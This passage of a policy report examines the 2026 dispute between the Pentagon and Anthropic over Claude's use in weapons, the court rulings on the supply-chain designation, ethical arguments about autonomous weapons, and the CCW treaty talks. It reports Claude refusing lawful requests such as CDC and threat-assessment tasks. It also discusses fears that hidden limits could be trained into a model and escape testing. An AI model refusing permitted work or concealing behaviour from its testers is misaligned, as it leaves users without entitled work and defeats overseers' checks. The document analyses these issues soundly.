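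The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, objected to a company dictating how the armed forces make operational decisions. The Pentagon did not argue that Claude was ready to run weapons alone, and Parnell said it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Toropin and O'Brien (2026), in *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*.

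There is a good case for this view. Governments, unlike suppliers, answer to voters and courts for how they fight. A supplier's terms may also be vaguer than the law. An officer facing a wave of missiles should not have to work out whether automatic fire counts as "lethal autonomous warfare" under a software contract. If five suppliers each had their own list of prohibited uses, planners would have to check all five.

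Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California court's order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But even a generous exception would be of little use to a commander who had to call the company first and had only two minutes to decide.

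The Pentagon also argued that commanders cannot rely on a model that might refuse a lawful task or stop working during an operation. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later appeal ruling, reports that Michael thought this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Media reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that he did not object to Claude's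 use in the operation.

Michael's distrust went further than refusals. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, quotes him as saying that he did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with Claude, because Anthropic's policy preferences might affect the model's outputs. An engineer would find that harder to notice than a refusal, since they would still receive an answer and might not realise it was poor.

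### Two laws and two rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Such a designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from sensitive systems. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

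Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. The law in her case covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or maliciously subvert a national security system. She held that Anthropic did not meet that definition and that Hegseth's decision was arbitrary. She also held that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by retaliating against it for its public criticism.

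Lin doubted that officials feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Claude as essential to national security. On 4 March, after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on contract terms. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Thayer (2026), writing on behalf of a think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

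The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. It had already refused in April to suspend it, partly because the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. (PJ Media reproduces a Bloomberg Law passage that credits the opinion to Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, but she dissented.)

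The law in this case, passed in 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. He rejected the retaliation claim because he thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

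Henderson read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings can coexist because the laws define the risk differently. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.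 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to run a weapon. The majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had enough evidence of risk to exclude a supplier. That is a much easier test to meet than showing that a model can safely choose targets.

### Is refusal a form of unreliability?

A model's refusal can be a reliability failure. A system that declines its lawful task has failed at it, just as an interceptor fails if it does not launch. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped resolve the problem. PJ Media, in a column that favours the Pentagon, reports that the appeal record also describes refusals of requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. A model that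 treats an analyst's report on a threat as a threat has made something like a recognition error.

But the Pentagon's warnings combined several possible causes, some more plausible than others. Lin's order sets out evidence about each, and the government did not dispute most of it.

| Possible cause | Could it stop Claude during an operation? |
|---|---|
| The contract prohibits the use | Not by itself, because Anthropic cannot enforce the terms through the software or see how the Pentagon uses it |
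| Anthropic changes the model or shuts it down remotely | No, because Anthropic has no access to a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems |
| Training has made the model refuse certain requests | Yes, if such a request comes up |

The Pentagon largely gave up the claim about remote access. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build limits into a future model and that the Pentagon's tests might not catch them, according to an Anthropic court filing quoted in Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

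This fear is reasonable, but it also weakens the case for putting such a model in a weapon. If tests can miss a tendency to refuse, they can also miss a tendency to attack the wrong thing. Someone who hides a limit on purpose can design it to escape testing, as the Pentagon could point out, but the tests of target recognisers showed that ordinary faults can escape testing too.

At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These remarks helped the Pentagon's case for excluding Claude, but they are at least as good a reason not to let a language model choose targets without supervision. The same concerns apply to Claude's competitors. Judge Lin noted that the government had conceded that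 the technology itself was no riskier than any other black-box model, so the only difference was distrust of Anthropic.

An army also has to weigh the harm refusals cause against the mistakes they prevent. Suppose officers order 1,000 attacks, 900 of them justified and 100 of them mistakes. A model that never refuses carries out all 1,000, so it acts correctly 900 times. A second model refuses 90 of the mistakes but also 45 of the justified attacks. It acts correctly 945 times, so by a simple count it is more reliable. But an army might reasonably prefer the first model if the 45 justified attacks were attempts to shoot down missiles heading for a town. If they were attacks on parked lorries, the first model's 90 additional wrongful attacks would be hard to defend.

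The Pentagon's complaint is more convincing as a complaint about predictability. Its own policy sometimes requires an autonomous weapon to break off an attack, so the Pentagon does not regard every stop as a failure. But commanders can plan for a stop or a refusal only if they know to expect it. Because copies of a model share its faults, many of them may also refuse the same task on the same day.

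The four questions can be put to both sides' fears, though these failures are hypothetical.

| Question | A weapon running Claude attacks the wrong target | Claude refuses a lawful task during an operation |
|---|---|---|
| What would have failed? | The model, and the decision to use it in the weapon | The model's training, and the decision to depend on it without a backup |
| Would a person approving each attack have prevented it? | Often, with a clear picture and enough time | No, though a person might do the task another way |
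| Would a better recogniser have prevented it? | Yes, if the model had misidentified the target | Yes, if the model had mistaken the task for a harmful one; no, if Anthropic had trained it to refuse that task |
| How much harm could follow before anyone could intervene? | Many wrongful attacks, if many weapons ran the same model | One delayed report or a failed defence, depending on the task and the backup |

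An army can remedy the second failure in fairly ordinary ways, by keeping a second model from another supplier or people who can do the work. No backup can undo a wrongful attack, which is a reason to accept some refusals in a weapon even though they would be intolerable in an office program.

### Directive 3000.09

If Anthropic had agreed to "any lawful use", the main American rule on putting Claude in an autonomous weapon would have been the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, described at the start of the report. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have preferred this phrase to "meaningful human control" at the treaty talks in Geneva.

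The directive does not specify what level of human judgement is appropriate for each weapon or require a person to approve each attack. A commander who decides when and where to launch a drone may have exercised enough judgement, even if the drone then finds and picks its own target. Parnell's promise of "human involvement" is similarly vague. Both could allow weapons that Amodei would regard as fully autonomous, if nobody could intervene after launch.

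The directive's rules on realistic testing and on new reviews after substantial software changes are more demanding and would be expensive to follow with a language model. Engineers can fix ordinary software by changing a few lines, but Lin explains that Anthropic cannot update Claude this way and has to train a replacement. Each new version used in a weapon could therefore need a full set of tests and another review.

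The Pentagon already evaluates each new version of Claude before using it. Testers give the model prompts that resemble real tasks, then compare its behaviour with human responses and a baseline. This is a sensible way to test an assistant that summarises intelligence, but it would not show how well the same model chooses targets through smoke while an enemy is trying to deceive it.

The directive is also less secure than a law, because the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 set a deadline for updating it that had passed by late September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current.

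In March the blogger thezvi argued in *AI #158* that everyone wanted to keep the directive on autonomous weapons and wait until the weapons were ready. Parnell's and Amodei's statements are broadly consistent with this. Anthropic still had a practical reason to want the limit in its contract, because the Pentagon could change the directive alone but needed Anthropic's agreement to change the contract.

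## A hypothetical weapon that makes fewer errors than soldiers

Amodei's main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's AI models are not reliable enough to run them. Suppose engineers build an autonomous weapon that mistakes civilians for enemy fighters less often than soldiers do. If reliability was the only problem, people have no more reason to object to this weapon than to the soldiers it replaces. If good objections remain, autonomy must be part of the problem.

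### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Ronald Arkin, who works on military robots, thinks machines could fight more ethically than people do. Sparrow opposes these weapons, but his *Robots and respect* (2016) sets out Arkin's reasons at length. A robot can take greater risks to make sure of a target, because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. It can have better sensors and combine information from many sources faster. It feels no fear or anger. It also need not share the human tendency to fit new facts to an old belief, which may have led a sailor on the Vincennes to report that a climbing airliner was descending.

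Arkin compares robots with how soldiers actually behave rather than how they should. *The Problem with Killer Robots* (Wood, 2020) cites a 2006 US Surgeon General's report on American troops in Iraq, in which 4% of soldiers and 7% of marines admitted harming non-combatants unnecessarily. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Troops with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically.

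These figures support Arkin on misconduct but not on misidentification, because a marine who beats a civilian in anger usually knows the person is a civilian. The percentages also count people who did something at least once, so they can't be compared with a recogniser's error rate, which counts mistakes per object. A robot that never gets angry might treat civilians better than soldiers do, even if it recognised them slightly less accurately. But it might also carry out a criminal order that some soldiers would refuse.

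Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", software that would hold the weapon to ethical rules. Sparrow objects that applying the rules takes judgement. The number of civilian deaths a commander may accept depends on what the attack would achieve and whether it could be achieved another way. A wounded soldier who can no longer fight may look just like one lying in ambush. A weapon could therefore identify people better than soldiers do and still be worse at deciding whom to attack. Sparrow thinks the need for such judgement will rule out ethical use against infantry or insurgents in cities for the foreseeable future. He concedes that autonomous weapons might recognise lawful targets more reliably than people do when used against tanks, ships or aircraft in a restricted area.

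### Simpson and Müller's tolerance level

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) adapt the engineering idea of a "tolerance level" to work out how many errors such a weapon should be allowed to make. In their usage, a system's tolerance level is how reliable it ought to be, given what it costs to build, how valuable it is, how much harm its failures would do and who would suffer from them.

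Their example is a bridge that must carry vehicles of up to 5 tons and last 100 years. If it collapses, who is to blame depends on the cause.

- If someone drove a 7-ton lorry over it, the driver is to blame.
- If the engineer used too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too.
- If the bridge met the legal standard but the standard was too low, the responsibility is public, provided that the engineer could not have been expected to know.
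- If the cause was a flood of a kind that comes once in 300 years, and building for it would have wasted money, nobody is to blame.

Simpson and Müller apply the same scheme to weapons. Public authorities must set a standard and license only weapons that meet it, engineers must build to that standard, and commanders must stay within the limits on use. Anyone who fails to do their part is responsible for the resulting deaths. If everyone does their part, some people may still die by mistake, but nobody is to blame. Their example is a permitted rate of one non-combatant attacked for every 100 combatants.

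A single death cannot show whether a weapon meets a standard of this kind. Simpson and Müller give the example of a malaria drug. If the standard allows 1 in 1,000 patients to hallucinate, one hallucinating patient doesn't show whether the drug meets it, so someone has to count the cases. Counting is much harder in war, and without a count an army can describe every mistake as one the standard permits. No such count appears to be public for the searching drones in Ukraine.

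Simpson and Müller set two conditions for the standard. A force that includes robots must put the enemy's civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows.

This may still seem unfair, because the robots protect one side's soldiers while the other side's civilians face a new danger they never agreed to. To test this objection, Simpson and Müller, partly following the philosopher James Lenman, consider ways of protecting 20 million people from a deadly risk.

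| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Help most people but endanger some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Help everyone unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in a million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| Help everyone equally | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Endangering some people to help the rest looks wrong even though it saves 29 lives, because it makes a million people five times as likely to die. Simpson and Müller think reliable robots would instead help everyone, though not equally. Soldiers would gain most, but civilians would gain too, because without the robots they would face human soldiers. Equal help would be fairer, but they argue it is impossible, since robots remove the risk to the soldiers they replace and can only reduce the risk to civilians.

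This argument assumes that the war would happen anyway. If robots halved the risk to civilians in each war but governments went to war three times as often, civilians' overall risk of being killed would rise by half. Simpson and Müller call the worry that robots would make it easier to go to war serious, and do not claim to have answered it.

Sparrow rejects any standard based on how soldiers behave. If soldiers typically kill three civilians for every ten combatants, that does not excuse a soldier who negligently kills two. He suggests that the standard for protecting civilians should be perfection. But his example is about negligence, and a soldier who takes every care and still misidentifies someone has not been negligent. A commander who sends soldiers into a town knows that some of them will make mistakes. If sending them is acceptable, it is hard to see why a commander may never send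 a weapon that makes fewer mistakes.

### A war without soldiers and a car without a driver

Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, describes an "ideal warfare scenario" in which countries agree to fight only with autonomous weapons, in a zone without civilians, and to accept the result. He compares this to a duel in which each side sends a champion. Madock thinks such a war must be permissible because nobody is hurt. But he argues that three common objections to autonomous weapons would still condemn it: that machines cannot respect their enemies, that they cannot act for moral reasons, and that nobody can answer for their errors. He concludes that these objections miss what matters most about war, which is that people suffer and die.

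The scenario is a good reason to doubt that using an autonomous weapon is always wrong. It is weaker against the objection about respect, because a robot that destroys another robot disrespects nobody. A critic can consistently accept robots fighting each other and object to robots killing people. The scenario also doesn't test whether the weapons can identify civilians correctly, because no civilians are present. Madock says he is not arguing for the use of autonomous weapons, only that philosophers have not yet identified what makes it wrong.

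Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compares autonomous weapons with self-driving cars. Both can malfunction, be hacked, or kill someone through an error that nobody chose. He observes that philosophers treat these risks as problems to solve in cars but as reasons to ban weapons. He thinks coping with a police officer's hand signals or an unexpected pedestrian is no easier for software than telling a soldier from a civilian. He considers it an empirical question whether either machine would make people safer.

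Dombrovszki is right that the possibility of malfunction cannot by itself justify banning autonomous weapons while welcoming self-driving cars. But the two differ in ways that affect reliability. Other drivers rarely try to make a car misread the road, whereas an enemy uses camouflage and decoys. Dombrovszki replies that everyone in a war wants soldiers and civilians to be easy to tell apart, but that is doubtful for guerrillas who dress as civilians. He also expects autonomous weapons to operate only in militarised zones, but Russia reportedly sent one to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. A car company can also learn from many ordinary journeys, while an army may have no comparable record before a war starts.

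### What remains when errors are rare

A lower error rate would answer some objections better than others.

| Objection | Kind | Would fewer errors answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon may fail in conditions outside its tests | Control | Only if it also makes fewer errors there |
| Many copies may make the same mistake together | Control | No, because a low average can hide this |
| Nobody may be able to stop it | Control | No, though people would need to stop it less often |
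| Nobody may be to blame for a wrongful death | Responsibility | No, though there would be fewer such deaths |
| Letting a machine kill people is disrespectful | Dignity | No, because this applies to correct attacks too |

Horowitz (2016) points out in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that weapons that follow their programming reliably may be fragile in situations it does not cover. His extreme case is a military version of the 2010 "flash crash", which high-frequency trading programs caused on the stock market. Autonomous weapons from several countries might also react to one another in ways that nobody intended. Armies would find this hard to test for, since they cannot usually run their enemies' software. Horowitz thinks the danger is small for a single munition that a person launches at a target, greater for a drone that patrols looking for insurgents, and greatest for software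 that plans whole operations.

Simpson and Müller's condition about risk does not exclude rare disasters. Among 100 villages of equal size, one weapon might mistakenly kill one person in each village, while another kills 100 people in a single village. If nobody knows beforehand which village that will be, every villager faces the same risk from both weapons. As with the fifty anti-radar drones, equal averages can come with very different worst cases, so the standard would also need a limit on the worst case.

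The objection about responsibility goes back to a 2007 article by Sparrow. He asked who would be to blame if an autonomous weapon bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender. He thought it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who cannot predict what a system that learns will do, or the commander, who did not control its choice. Blaming the machine would be pointless because nobody can punish it.

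Simpson and Müller reply that commanders who arm child soldiers are responsible for whom the children kill, even though the children partly make their own choices. This is a good answer when someone has used a weapon carelessly, but it does not cover mistakes by a weapon that everyone built, tested and used properly. For those mistakes, they accept that nobody may be to blame. That seems tolerable if the weapon saves lives, particularly if the army compensates the victims' families regardless of fault. Existing weapons raise the same problem. Horowitz notes that nobody was personally accountable for the Patriot malfunction in 2003 and asks whether autonomous weapons should have to meet a higher standard. By 2016 Sparrow suspected that his argument needed a richer kind of autonomy than many planned weapons would have.

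Sparrow's objection about respect would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argues that soldiers must treat even their enemies as people, and that this relationship is missing if a machine decides whom to kill. But he acknowledges that if the weapon is only a tool, the commander who launches it is the one who kills, and may know as much about the victims as an officer who fires a cruise missile at a place 1,000 kilometres away.

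Sparrow therefore relies partly on convention. Mutilating a dead enemy causes the victim no suffering, but it is wrong because it expresses contempt. He thinks public hostility to killer robots shows that people see them similarly, as a means of treating human beings "like vermin".

Simpson and Müller expect this feeling to fade as robots become familiar, just as people came to accept artillery. Zając (2024), in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, argues that an army already respects enemy soldiers as far as it can by obeying the laws of war, and that critics have identified no further duty that a robot would violate. Sparrow admits that an objection based on convention is much weaker than many critics would like, but he thinks it is enough to justify a treaty. He may be right for as long as most people share the feeling. But the objection is about who or what should kill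 people, so it gives little support to the claim that the weapons are out of control. It also hardly applies to a system that shoots down missiles.

### Machine, soldier or both

The comparison so far is between a machine alone and soldiers alone, but an army can also combine them. Suppose the weapon kills a farmer because it misclassifies his spade as a rifle.

1. The recogniser failed.
2. A person approving the attack might have prevented it. Soldiers make more mistakes than this weapon overall, but they may not make the same ones.
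3. A better recogniser would have prevented it.
4. The harm could be one death, or many if other copies make the same mistake about spades.

This case supports neither side, because both remedies might have worked. But it shows that a person can be useful even if the machine is better at the task.

Suppose that out of 1,000 civilians, soldiers alone would fire at 20 and the weapon alone would fire at 10. If an attack requires both the weapon and a soldier to identify an enemy independently, at most 10 civilians come under fire. If their mistakes are unrelated, the average is 0.2. But more enemies would escape. If the weapon and the soldiers each overlook 10% of enemies, together they could overlook up to 20%. Automation bias would also reduce the benefit.

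This creates a problem for anyone who uses Simpson and Müller's argument to defend full autonomy. They require the risk to civilians to be as low as technology allows, so if human approval lowers it further, the army should keep that approval. They could reply that requiring approval is not a reasonable precaution when an enemy is jamming the radio link or a missile is seconds away. Sparrow agrees that waiting for a person would sacrifice the speed and independence that make autonomous weapons attractive. The case for autonomy based on the hypothetical weapon is therefore strongest when a person cannot take part in time or would add nothing.

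Several of the advantages Arkin describes also do not require autonomy. A remotely controlled robot can approach a suspect without risking a soldier's life, and it can carry the same sensors. Its operator may still be tired or angry, but is not under fire. A fair test of autonomy would compare the autonomous weapon with this robot as well as with a frightened soldier at a checkpoint.

The number of attacks matters too. Soldiers who make 100 attacks with an error rate of 2% attack the wrong people twice, while a weapon that makes 1,000 attacks with an error rate of 1% does so ten times. An army that reported only its error rate could therefore claim an improvement while killing more civilians by mistake. Simpson and Müller avoid this problem by comparing the total risk to civilians rather than the errors per attack.

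For the sake of argument, Wood accepts Arkin's claims about what these machines can do, but draws a different conclusion. A machine that aims better than any soldier and doesn't need to protect itself could wound enemy fighters in the leg instead of trying to kill them. The laws of war prohibit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, so Wood argues that the machine should not be designed to kill. If killing is necessary, the machine can request a person's approval first.

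Wood allows that a lethal version could be lawful if it offered a large enough military advantage, and an army would probably say that it did. Leg wounds can also be fatal. But his proposal would still help with errors, because the farmer with the spade might survive.

### Who has to prove that the weapon is reliable?

Zając divides the burden of proof between defenders and critics of autonomous weapons. Defenders must show, through rigorous and realistic tests, that each design can comply with the laws of war. He suspects that many designs that use machine learning will fail. Critics must prove their other objections, because a government has a duty to protect its citizens and would lose a powerful means of doing so if it gave up these weapons. He says this would be a serious sacrifice for countries such as Ukraine, Taiwan and South Korea. He also requires critics to appeal to values that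 everyone accepts and to standards they would apply to other weapons.

Zając thinks one plausible example is enough to defeat the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply. His example is an uncrewed fighter that attacks enemy aircraft in airspace closed to civilian flights, where crews have no practical way to surrender except by bailing out. This answers the claim well, but it depends on the airspace really being closed. Flight 655 was in its assigned corridor near a naval battle. Closing the airspace to airliners would also not have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18 that Patriot crews shot down, since both were friendly military aircraft.

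Zając's division is less convincing for the other objections. He places the burden of proof on critics because of the weapons' military advantage, but admits that this advantage is somewhat speculative and assumes it for the sake of argument. Defenders who rely on this advantage should have to show that it exists. A fault shared by many copies is also hard to place in his division, because it could lead both to unlawful attacks and to a wider war. The army and the manufacturer have the software and the test results, so they are much better placed than critics to show whether such a fault is likely.

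Existing law places part of the burden on governments. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Wood takes this to mean that states must establish that a lethal autonomous weapon is lawful before they use it. The article does not require them to determine whether the weapon performs better than soldiers, and Wood thinks this comparison is misleading because an autonomous weapon is a weapon, not a combatant.

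An army that wants to justify its weapon by comparing it with soldiers would have to test both on the same scenes. If soldiers wrongly fire at 1 civilian in 100, the weapon would have to spare about 300 civilians in a row before testers could be 95% confident that it did better, and the test conditions would have to be as varied as those of a war. The American exercise with Maven in 2020 was a comparison of this general kind, but the published figures do not show how often the soldiers or the software would have mistaken a civilian vehicle for a tank.

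## Treaty proposals on unpredictable weapons

An army that tests its own weapon also decides what result is good enough. A treaty could set a common standard, and governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few can block a proposal that most others support.

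### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants a legally binding agreement that would

- prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- prohibit autonomous weapons that target people;
- restrict all other autonomous weapons by type of target, duration, area and human supervision.

Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reports that in November 2026 the ICRC repeated its call for the two bans and for restrictions on the remaining weapons.

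The ban on unpredictable weapons follows from the rule against indiscriminate attacks, which commanders can hardly obey if they cannot foresee what a weapon will hit. The word "explain" makes the ban stricter, because a recogniser can be reliable even if nobody knows how it reaches its answers. If the ban requires an explanation of every decision, it would probably exclude most weapons that use neural networks. If it only requires an explanation of the conditions in which the recogniser fails, engineers could meet it with better tests.

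The moral reason for banning the targeting of people is close to Sparrow's objection that a machine cannot respect those it kills. The practical reason is that a weapon may fail to detect that a soldier is surrendering or badly wounded and is no longer a lawful target. According to Anews, the UN human rights office added that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain such weapons unless states prohibit them. A ban would probably make the weapons scarcer but would not stop everyone, since the computer that investigators found in Zaporizhzhia costs only a few hundred dollars.

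This ban would miss some weapons that target objects but kill people, such as the Zaporizhzhia drone, whose software was reportedly searching for propane tanks. The ICRC's restrictions would be more useful in such cases, because a limit on target types could exclude petrol stations and a limit on area could exclude cities. Limits on time and area also reduce surprises, and supervision gives someone a chance to stop the weapon.

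Rules about autonomy limit what a weapon may do without a person, while rules about reliability, which here includes predictability, concern how well the weapon must work. The ban on unpredictable weapons is mainly a rule about reliability, since better engineering could make a weapon comply. The ban on targeting people is a rule about autonomy, because it would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. The restrictions are rules about both autonomy and reliability.

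### What the expert group adopted

In 2023 the CCW's members asked a group of government experts to agree on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (Italy's disarmament representation, 2026).

A week later its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result to the CCW's members, and delegates described what they had won and lost. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records their remarks. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes the draft as it stood on 1 September. Together, the two documents show roughly what happened to each element.

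| Element | Outcome | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| A definition based on the ability to identify, select and attack targets without human intervention | Kept | Autonomy |
| Control and human judgement, as needed to comply with the law | Kept | Autonomy |
| Limits on target type, time, area, scale and number of attacks | In the draft; the final report has only some of the control measures | Both |
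| Only a person may change the weapon's targets or mission | Dropped | Autonomy |
| The ability to deactivate the weapon | In the draft; not among the losses that states listed | Autonomy |
| People can understand the weapon's likely effects in different circumstances | Kept | Reliability |
| A legal review of each weapon | In the text a few hours before adoption | Both |
| A new review after modification | Dropped | Reliability |
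| Technical requirements for tests | Left for later talks | Reliability |
| Weapons must be reliable, predictable and traceable | Dropped | Reliability |
| Measures against bias | Kept | Reliability |
| An express ban on weapons with unpredictable effects | Dropped | Reliability |

The definition is broad. Before the group adopted it, In den Bosch stated for the record that whether a system meets it depends on what the system can do, not what its makers designed it to do (the United Nations published a transcript). On this reading, a Patriot battery would probably count even in semi-automatic mode, because it could also fire without its crew's approval.

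He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which appears to mark an exception. It means a group, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen. A category like "tanks", within which the machine selects targets, does not qualify. Harpy, which searches for any radar in its library, would therefore fall under the definition, whereas a drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked probably would not. This explanation nearly settles what "specific" means in the definition, but it does not make either weapon unlawful.

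The main rule about autonomy is much less precise. The group changed the draft's reference to human judgment and control to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that people exercise the control.

Italy understood that people may exercise control directly or indirectly. Türkiye stated that the phrase does not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of use. A commander's decision to launch a searching drone might therefore be enough control, as under the Pentagon's directive. The ICRC welcomed the principle but complained that the report mostly restated general rules and lacked the operational guidance that developers and soldiers need.

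The rule that only a person may change the mission would have addressed a danger, since a drone that can choose new targets or extend its own search is no longer bound by its commander's limits. Türkiye had accepted the rule on the understanding that the weapon could still navigate and protect itself within limits a person had approved. France and Norway later listed the subject among the final report's omissions.

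It is less clear whether the ability to deactivate was kept. Human Rights Watch had urged states to keep it. None of the governments that listed omissions a week later mentioned it, which is weak evidence that it remained in some form. But an Egyptian organisation, Maat for Peace, was still demanding it at the same meeting.

In the new draft, the clause on understanding only required that people be able to understand a weapon, a small change that may matter more than it seems. In den Bosch told delegates on 3 September that it is difficult to ensure that people do understand one (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Patriot would arguably have met the new requirement in 2003, since crews could have learned how its automatic mode worked, even though on Hawley's account it surprised the officer who ordered the launchers up.

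### Why the reliability rules disappeared

The words "reliability" and "predictability" appeared in some drafts but not others. In January 2026, observers complained that the December draft lacked them (Acheson 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). Ireland says that the June draft included them, and Human Rights Watch found them in the text on 1 September, but they were gone by the end of that week. Brazil, Norway, Mexico and Cuba complained about the loss, though Brazil overstated the point by saying the language had been in "all the previous versions". Austria blamed "a few delegations", which it did not name, for fundamental last-minute changes.

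The final report kept a general rule about human control but dropped the general requirement of reliability. This is surprising if the dispute is between people who want to limit autonomy and people who want reliable weapons. A government that opposes limits on autonomy should readily accept a demand for reliable weapons, because its own army wants them too.

A likely explanation is that governments worried about the legal status of the words. In den Bosch said that some delegations objected to terms in the draft that were not agreed in the laws of war and had no shared meaning. The American delegate wanted the text to separate statements of existing law from everything else. The laws of war govern what armies may attack, but they do not set an error rate for a recogniser. A government may want reliable weapons but not want other countries to judge whether its own are reliable enough.

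The same disagreement affected testing. According to a United Nations transcript of the September session, one delegation wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat and supported an ICRC suggestion that they be representative. In March, *Box IV* (2026), a statement by the Stop Killer Robots coalition of campaign groups, had argued that requirements the draft listed as additional to states' legal duties should become duties themselves. France later listed the technical features of tests among the subjects experts still had to discuss. The report therefore does little to answer the critics' objection that a good result on a test range may not carry over to a war.

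### The November conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for the review conference they hold every five years. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had jointly asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

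The UN talks ran into the early hours of 21 November, and supporters of a treaty got less than they had sought. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but the decision itself creates no new restrictions. In 2028 the group will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

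The CCW's members have agreed for the first time to develop an instrument, not only to discuss what might go into one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding agreement was still open. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the decision is an advance but the members could spend two years developing an instrument that is not legally binding.

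In October, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, according to the ICRC statement quoted by Anews. A year earlier, 156 states had backed a milder request for the CCW to finish its list of elements "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots (2025) noted.

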